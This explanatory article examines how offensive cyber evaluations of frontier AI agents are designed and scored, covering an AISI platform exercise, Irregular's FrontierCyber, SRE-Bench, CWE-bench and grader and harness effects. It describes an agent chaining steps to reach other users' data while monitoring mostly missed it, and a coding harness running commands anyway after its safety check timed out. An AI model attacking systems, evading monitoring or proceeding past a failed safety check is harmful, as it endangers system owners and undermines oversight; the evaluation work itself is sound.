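In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI also tested agents on a separate copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the one its staff use but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and looked for ways to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see.

Several models found serious mistakes in how AISI had set up the platform. For less than £150, one model combined five steps into an attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the flaw or known about it in advance, so the exercise is better evidence about real systems than a model completing a cyber range.

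A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. AISI doesn't describe anybody trying to stop the agent, so the attack might have failed against a team that acted on those alerts. AISI also gives no scores for individual models, so readers can't compare the results with the models' benchmark rankings.

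The exercise also showed a problem with counting reported flaws. Models produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings when they reviewed the source code without attacking the running system. Many of these flaws were less serious than their ratings, or could not be exploited because another part of the system already prevented the attack. Experienced engineers spent so much time sorting the warnings that this method, the easiest to set up, needed the most human work.

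### FrontierCyber and real devices

A one-off exercise like this is hard to repeat with another model, because the owners fix the flaws the first model finds. The security company Irregular has tried to make tests on real systems repeatable. Its *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on physical phones and routers, databases, online services and widely used software libraries, with their normal defences where the setup allows. Nobody plants a flaw, and the agent isn't told where to look. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but Irregular marks these separately because they don't test whether an agent can find new flaws.

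Each challenge fixes an environment (the system and its settings), an objective (such as reading the messages on a phone) and a configuration (the agent's starting access, tools and budget). The agent can choose any route. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that becomes available only when it reaches the objective.

Irregular also looks for signs of partial success. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never completes the attack.

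Difficulty is much harder to judge without planted flaws. When testers plant a flaw, they know that a solution exists and roughly what it takes. FrontierCyber's testers have to estimate difficulty before the run, using factors such as the programming language, how closely others have already examined the code, the agent's starting access and the strength of the protections. They sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then revise the estimates after the run based on what the agents achieved.

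The revision is sensible, but it risks circular reasoning. If testers lower a challenge's difficulty rating because an agent solved it, they can't then use that rating to judge how impressive the agent's success was. Results from other models or human experts would help avoid this.

Difficulty also changes over time as developers fix flaws and publish details of them. Irregular therefore saves dated snapshots of the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. It advises against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot, because a flaw may have become public in between.

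Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models on the same snapshot:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

The overall gap of 23 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The difficulty bands are less convincing, because both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three of the lower bands. The estimates clearly identified challenges that were too hard for either model but did little to separate the rest. Irregular says individual estimates can be wrong and readers should look at the whole suite rather than any one challenge.

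Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape. Astra also found a new flaw in a widely used database, including its latest release, and could use it to run commands on the server.

Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit new flaws "across many well-protected systems". These statements are compatible only if a well-protected system can be less than fully hardened, and neither company defines the difference precisely.

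FrontierCyber doesn't yet test whether an agent can avoid detection, although Irregular says it could add this. The two posts don't list the challenges, give results for each one or say how many fall into each difficulty band. Irregular has promised a fuller report, and it has a good reason to keep some details secret while developers fix the flaws. Until more is public, outsiders have to trust its account of how hard the challenges are and whether the agents solved them.

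Irregular wants to keep ordinary benchmarks. It says controlled tests "remain essential" because they are repeatable, have a clear scope and allow objective grading. Even once the strongest models score near the maximum, these tests can still help evaluators compare smaller models and notice when a new version gets worse.

### Why two models can't establish a correlation

In the CyberGym team's search of 431 projects, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found 7, the same order as their benchmark scores.

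The difference in discoveries is probably not due to chance. If the two models were equally good at finding flaws, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would happen less than 1% of the time. But this shows only that GPT-5 was better at the search. A comparison of two models provides little evidence on whether CyberGym scores predict success in such searches, however many projects the models search.

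Two models can come in only two orders, so a benchmark that had nothing to do with finding zero-days would still get the order right half the time. Calculating a correlation doesn't help either. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the result is 1 or −1 unless the models tie. With n models, the chance that two unrelated rankings agree completely is

1/n!

which is 17% for three models, 4% for four and 0.8% for five.

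Measuring how strong the connection is takes many more. Statisticians usually convert the correlation r to a quantity z, whose standard error depends only on the number of models:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), SE = 1/√(n − 3)

If a study of ten models found a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and results on live systems, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95, so the benchmark could be anything from a weak predictor to an excellent one. With 30 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.90.

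Even a precise correlation between benchmark scores and results on live systems could mislead if the models differ greatly in age. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores on a chemistry exam would probably also correlate with the number of zero-days they find. GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4.1, so almost any difficult test would have ranked them correctly. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a much stricter check.

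It is also easier to predict how models will rank than how much each will find. GPT-5's score of 22% on CyberGym, for example, was not enough on its own to predict how many zero-days it would find.

### Evidence from more models

AgentCyberRange allows a comparison of six models across its two tracks, ranges and web applications. On three-run averages, the models rank in the same order on both tracks, except that two tie on web applications. The rank correlation is 0.99, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Unrelated rankings would agree this well only once in 360 cases.

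On single attempts, the correlation drops to 0.61. For instance, Qwen-3.7-Max came fourth on the web applications and second on the ranges. So scores can carry over from one realistic task to another, but a single run may be too noisy to show it. But both tracks are tests by the same team, with the same tools and similar limits, and a live network would be a bigger change.

AISI's results for open models, whose files anyone can download, are less encouraging, because scores on short tasks overstated how well two of these models would do on The Last Ones range. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range.

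AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a particular security skill or because they lost track of a long task. If they lost track, adding short tasks to a benchmark wouldn't improve its predictions.

Two models with nearly equal scores on short tasks can also differ greatly in exploitation. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws and Opus 4.7 exploited 7. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had classified the flaw as unexploitable. Persistence matters much more on such tasks than on tasks with a known solution.

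On Irregular's short, well-defined challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and Astra scored 100% in both. Sol's scores were too high for Astra to beat by much, yet Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. Evasion was the only group of short challenges with much room to improve, and there Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%, which is a reason not to assume that Astra's progress on FrontierCyber would carry over to networks with active defenders.

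Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, argue that current benchmarks give little guidance on which agent will do best against real targets. They don't test this claim directly, because their three targets are open-source applications built to be vulnerable, not systems that anyone depends on. The team, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, proposes a different way to score agents. An agent reports every flaw it finds, a language model matches the reports to a list of known flaws, and experts periodically check the unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list.

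Even a simple target can contain many flaws that its original test didn't measure. One of the three targets came from a CTF-style benchmark that gave credit only for finding a flag, but the team listed 20 flaws in that target. The three targets have 108 listed flaws in total, and no agent found them all in a single run.

The results also depended on the harness used to run the model. Conde and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times in each of two harnesses, Strix and PentAGI, and combined the findings for each harness. With Strix, the combined runs found nearly twice the share of known flaws that an average run did, and the reports stayed fairly accurate. With PentAGI, false reports accumulated, and the combined result scored below the average of the separate runs on a measure that gives extra weight to accuracy. A benchmark score for Sonnet alone could not have predicted that difference.

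## How far do run settings and graders shape the score on a realistic target?

Even when the model and target stay the same, a score can change with the harness, how much reasoning testers allow, how they count refusals, and what the grader accepts as a correct answer. These choices can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

### What changed between two versions of a paper

In the abstract of an August 2026 version of their SRE-Bench paper, Spence and colleagues called reverse engineering "largely unsolved". GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the five models they had tested, fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. In a later version, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% on an average attempt (pass@1) and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts (pass@4).

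The two sets of figures come from different models and settings. In the August test, every model used the same simple harness, could only run shell commands, and had at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. The later figures come from internal tests that the developers ran with their own harnesses and without safeguards or spending limits.

Sol was run in both tests at maximum reasoning effort, and its score rose from 31.5% to 55.8%. Since the model was the same, those 24 points came from the settings. Replacing Sol with Astra under the later settings added 32 points, and counting the best of four attempts added another 11. By this calculation, the switch to Astra accounts for slightly less than half of the total rise from 31.5% to 99.2%.

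However, the split depends on the order of the steps. Astra also ran under the public test's limits, where it solved 82.3% of the binaries that produced a gradable result. That is 51 points more than Sol, and the internal settings then add only about 6 more. Sol apparently depended on generous settings much more than Astra did. In both calculations, the new model made a large difference and the August score understated what Sol could do. The August conclusion was too strong, but it had some basis, since Sol still failed in 44% of its attempts under the better settings.

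### Effort and budget

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. The table shows pass@1 in SRE-Bench's internal tests and the average output per attempt, in thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
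| Low | – | – | 52.3% | 21 | 53.1% | 118 |
| Medium | 5.8% | 29 | 72.2% | 34 | 59.9% | 143 |
| High | 16.7% | 71 | 74.7% | 39 | 66.8% | 170 |
| Extra high | 41.2% | 143 | 77.7% | 43 | 77.9% | 240 |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 242 | 88.0% | 70 | 82.1% | 321 |

Sol wrote about eight times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort, and it solved nearly ten times as many binaries. A tester who ran it only at medium effort would have concluded that it could hardly do this work. Its score was still rising steeply at the last increase in effort, so the 55.8% it reached at maximum may not be its limit.

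At medium effort, Astra beat Sol's best score with about a seventh of the output, so extra effort doesn't explain its lead. Effort settings also aren't equivalent across companies' models. Opus 5.5 wrote more at low effort than Astra did at maximum, so running every model at "high", as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did on CWE-bench, doesn't give them equal resources. Comparing scores at the same cost would be fairer for someone choosing a product, but someone assessing a danger needs the highest score a well-funded attacker could reach.

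Few outside testers can afford to look for that highest score. Spence and colleagues estimate that the 16,768 internal runs would have cost about $566,000 at public prices. The August test of five models cost $31,400.

A higher effort setting doesn't always raise the score. On EVMbench's tasks of exploiting smart contracts, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at low effort and 29.2% at the highest setting. They suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks, but the drop could easily be chance, because it amounts to two of the test's 24 points and most configurations ran only once. Medium effort scored lowest, at 16.7%, which also looks more like noise than a steady decline. On the detection tasks, which cover 120 flaws, the same model improved slightly with more effort, from 24.2% to 28.3%.

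### Refusals

Astra scored 82.3% in SRE-Bench's public test, succeeding in 149 of 181 gradable runs. The other 81 of the 262 runs produced nothing to grade, largely because of refusals. Counting those 81 as failures lowers the score to 56.9%. If Astra had solved all of them, the score would have been 87.8%.

The missing runs aren't a random sample, because they include all 64 games. In the internal tests, without safeguards, Astra solved about 68% of its attempts on the games and 94% on everything else. Leaving the games out therefore makes the public score look better. If Astra had solved 68% of the games and 82.3% of the other 17 missing binaries, its score on the full set would have been about 79%. This estimate is rough, because the public test had tighter limits.

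How to count refusals depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to use the released model should count them as failures, since the task is still undone. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be should not, because an attacker may get around the safeguards or obtain a version without them. Excluding refused tasks from the score partly solves this, but it works badly if the model refuses some kinds of task more than others. Testing the model without safeguards is better, but usually only the developer and its partners can do that.

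Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a refusal as a failure on CWE-bench. That rule suits a test of repair, because a company gains nothing from an agent that declines to fix its code. But it means Astra's score of 64.2% doesn't separate refusals from failed repairs. The team has released the records of all 4,400 attempts on the public tasks, so outsiders can count the refusals there and see how much they lower the scores.

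Grok 4.5 lost 44 of its 262 runs in the August test, nearly all because it exceeded its context window, the limit on how much text a model can consider at once. Spence and colleagues exclude these runs from the averages, as they do refusals. Unlike refusals, they should arguably count as failures, because the agent tried the task and couldn't finish it with the harness it had. Excluding them makes little difference here, since Grok fully solved only two binaries.

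### Harness and prompt

Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness by running the same models on EVMbench's detection tasks in both OpenCode, an open-source harness, and the model developer's own harness, Claude Code or Codex CLI. They tested three models, one of them at four effort levels, which gave six comparisons. Scores were 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points higher with OpenCode in five comparisons and 1.7 points lower in the other.

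They argue, correctly, that differences of this size can change a ranking. With OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort found six more flaws and came joint 11th out of 26 configurations instead of joint 21st. It is less certain that OpenCode is the better harness. If the two kinds of harness were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still happen about 22% of the time, and four of the six comparisons used the same model. The results are better evidence that places in the middle of such a ranking mean little than that any one harness is superior.

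The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the harness. In SRE-Bench's internal tests, adding one sentence explaining how the grader judged malware cleanup raised Opus 5.5's overall score from 76.3% to 82.1%. Only 64 of the 262 binaries are malware, so if the sentence affected only those, Opus 5.5's score on them rose by about 24 points. That would mean many of its earlier failures on malware came from misunderstanding the assignment rather than the program. Mythos 5.1 gained less than one point, so the unclear instructions had distorted the comparison between the two models.

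Le and colleagues tested a more basic kind of instruction in their patching study at Northwestern University. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice on every bug, once with the exact commands for building and testing the project and once without. On the 25 bugs in C and C++, the commands raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%. On Rust bugs the share rose from 80% to 84%, and on Go bugs it fell from 72.6% to 69.4%.

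The explanation is convincing. Go and Rust projects nearly all use the same few standard commands, while C and C++ projects have many different build systems. An agent that can't build the program can't check whether its patch works. But the 20-point gain comes from only five more bugs in a single pair of runs. Even if the commands had helped on five bugs and hurt on none, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

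### Patches that only stop the crash

Graders matter more for repair than for attack. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a successful attack "self-certifying", because a working exploit proves that the attack succeeded. A patch that blocks one exploit may leave other ways to reach the same flaw, or may remove the feature that contained it.

Le and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their grader first builds the patched program and runs the crashing input ten times, in case the crash is intermittent. It then runs the project's older tests, and finally the tests the maintainers added with their own fix. The table shows the share of the 112 bugs for which each model's patch passed.

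| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. The older tests were little help in finding these patches, since nearly every patch passed them.

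A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong, as one of the PHP bugs shows. PHP's range() function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and calling it with a number and an empty list crashed the program. The maintainers corrected the check that had mistaken these arguments for text. Another plausible patch adds a check just before the point of the crash and reports an error unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests. But the second also rejects a number paired with a piece of text such as '0', which PHP is supposed to accept, and the maintainers' new test detects this.

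In Le and colleagues' results, the score on the maintainers' tests rose by 17 points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the share of stopped crashes rose by less than 13 points. These results don't support their claim that newer models improve only marginally on the maintainers' tests. The gap between the two scores is still large, but it shrank from 34 points to 29.

The maintainers' tests can also be too strict, because they reflect one team's decisions about how the software should behave. A patch that closes the security hole in another way may fail them. The share of good patches from Opus 4.7 is therefore probably between 60.7% and 90.2%. Le and colleagues call 60.7% a lower bound on patch quality.

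Showing the agent the input that the grader will use can widen this gap. For the Go bugs, that input is a short, readable program, and giving Sonnet 4.0 access to it raised the share of stopped crashes from 69.4% to 95.2% but raised the score on the maintainers' tests only from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, most of the inputs were binary files, and the agents already had an error report that pointed to the fault. Access to the inputs changed neither score for those languages.

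These results suggest an explanation besides memory and lookup for the 97.3% that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored on SEC-bench. The original grading relies on a single crashing input, so *PatchBench* raises the possibility that some passing patches merely suppress the crash or break something else. The Northwestern results make that plausible, though their failure rate may not apply to a newer model and different bugs.

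Language models can grade fairly reliably when the question is narrow, such as whether a report in EVMbench's detection tasks describes the known flaw. Peng and colleagues tested three such judges on reports they had altered. Each judge accepted all 120 reports that still described the right flaw. GPT-5 also accepted 3 of 120 incorrect reports, and the two newer judges accepted one each. When a false claim that the findings were correct was added, GPT-5 accepted four incorrect reports and the newer judges accepted one each. Errors at that rate would add only one or two flaws to an agent's score, although real reports may be vaguer than these artificial ones.

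### Correct work that counts as failure

Graders and harnesses can also make an agent look worse than it is. Some of Le and colleagues' runs with Claude Code took far too long, although each command finished in under a second when they ran it themselves. Claude Code was sending every command to a second, smaller model for a safety check before running it. The testers' system had no connection to that model, so each request timed out after about two minutes, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway.

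None of this appeared in the agent's transcript. Thirty commands would waste the full hour an agent gets on CWE-bench. Changing one setting fixed the delay, but a tester could easily mistake it for evidence that agents can't handle realistic programs, because large projects take more commands to explore and so lose the most time.

A second error penalised good practice. The agent had to repair a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework. It fixed the flaw correctly and rewrote an existing test to cover the new behaviour. The maintainers had changed the same lines of the test file, so their version conflicted with the agent's when the grader tried to insert it. The grader recorded a failure without running the test.

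In one complete run, such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the bugs, although some of those patches may have been wrong anyway. An agent that never writes tests would avoid the conflicts, so they can favour the less careful of two agents. The team now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests. They found that SWE-bench doesn't handle these conflicts.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for both kinds of grading error while they built CWE-bench. Panels of AI judges examined the agents' patches, and people reviewed cases where a panel disagreed with the automatic grader. The team added checks where the grader had accepted incomplete repairs. They replaced checks tied to a particular fix with checks of the program's behaviour where the grader had rejected good repairs. This method would miss errors that the judges and the grader share, but the team also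 reviewed every task by hand and published 100 of the graders for others to inspect.

### Choosing one answer out of four

Even with a perfect grader, a score can be misleading if it counts only the best of several answers, as pass@4 does. In practice, someone has to choose one of the four answers without knowing how the grader would mark them.

In SRE-Bench's internal tests at maximum effort, Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 191 of the 262 binaries and in none on two. On the other 69, some of its answers were right and others wrong. Suppose that the agent picks a correct answer on those mixed binaries with probability s. The share of binaries for which it hands in a correct answer is then

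score = 191/262 + (69/262) × s

which is 72.9% plus 26.3% of s. Choosing at random gives s = 0.57 and a score of 88.0%, the same as pass@1. Only an agent that always recognises its correct answers would reach 99.2%.

The difference is much larger on some tasks. On the Rust version of the game, Astra solved 35.9% on an average attempt but 93.8% in at least one of four attempts. The game gives no sign when a player triggers a hidden behaviour, so an agent may find it hard to tell a correct series of moves from a wrong one. By contrast, an agent that has written a decompressor can compress a file of its own and check whether the decompressor restores it.

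Pass@4 can also rank agents wrongly for a given use. On CWE-bench, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.6% on pass@4, slightly above Astra's 72.8%. But Astra repaired the flaw in 138 of the 250 tasks on all four attempts, compared with 92 for DeepSeek. A company that has to trust a single patch would do better with Astra, unless it can reliably test patches for a flaw it doesn't yet know about.

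An attacker may prefer DeepSeek if it is about as good at exploitation as the other model, which CWE-bench doesn't measure. An attempt costs $0.04 with DeepSeek and $3.87 with the other model, so the attacker could make more than 90 attempts for the price of one. The attacker can also tell when an exploit works. Making many attempts is less of an advantage when failures alert a defender.

Spence and colleagues propose having the agent choose one of its four answers before the grader sees any of them. That would measure s directly, but they haven't run this test yet.
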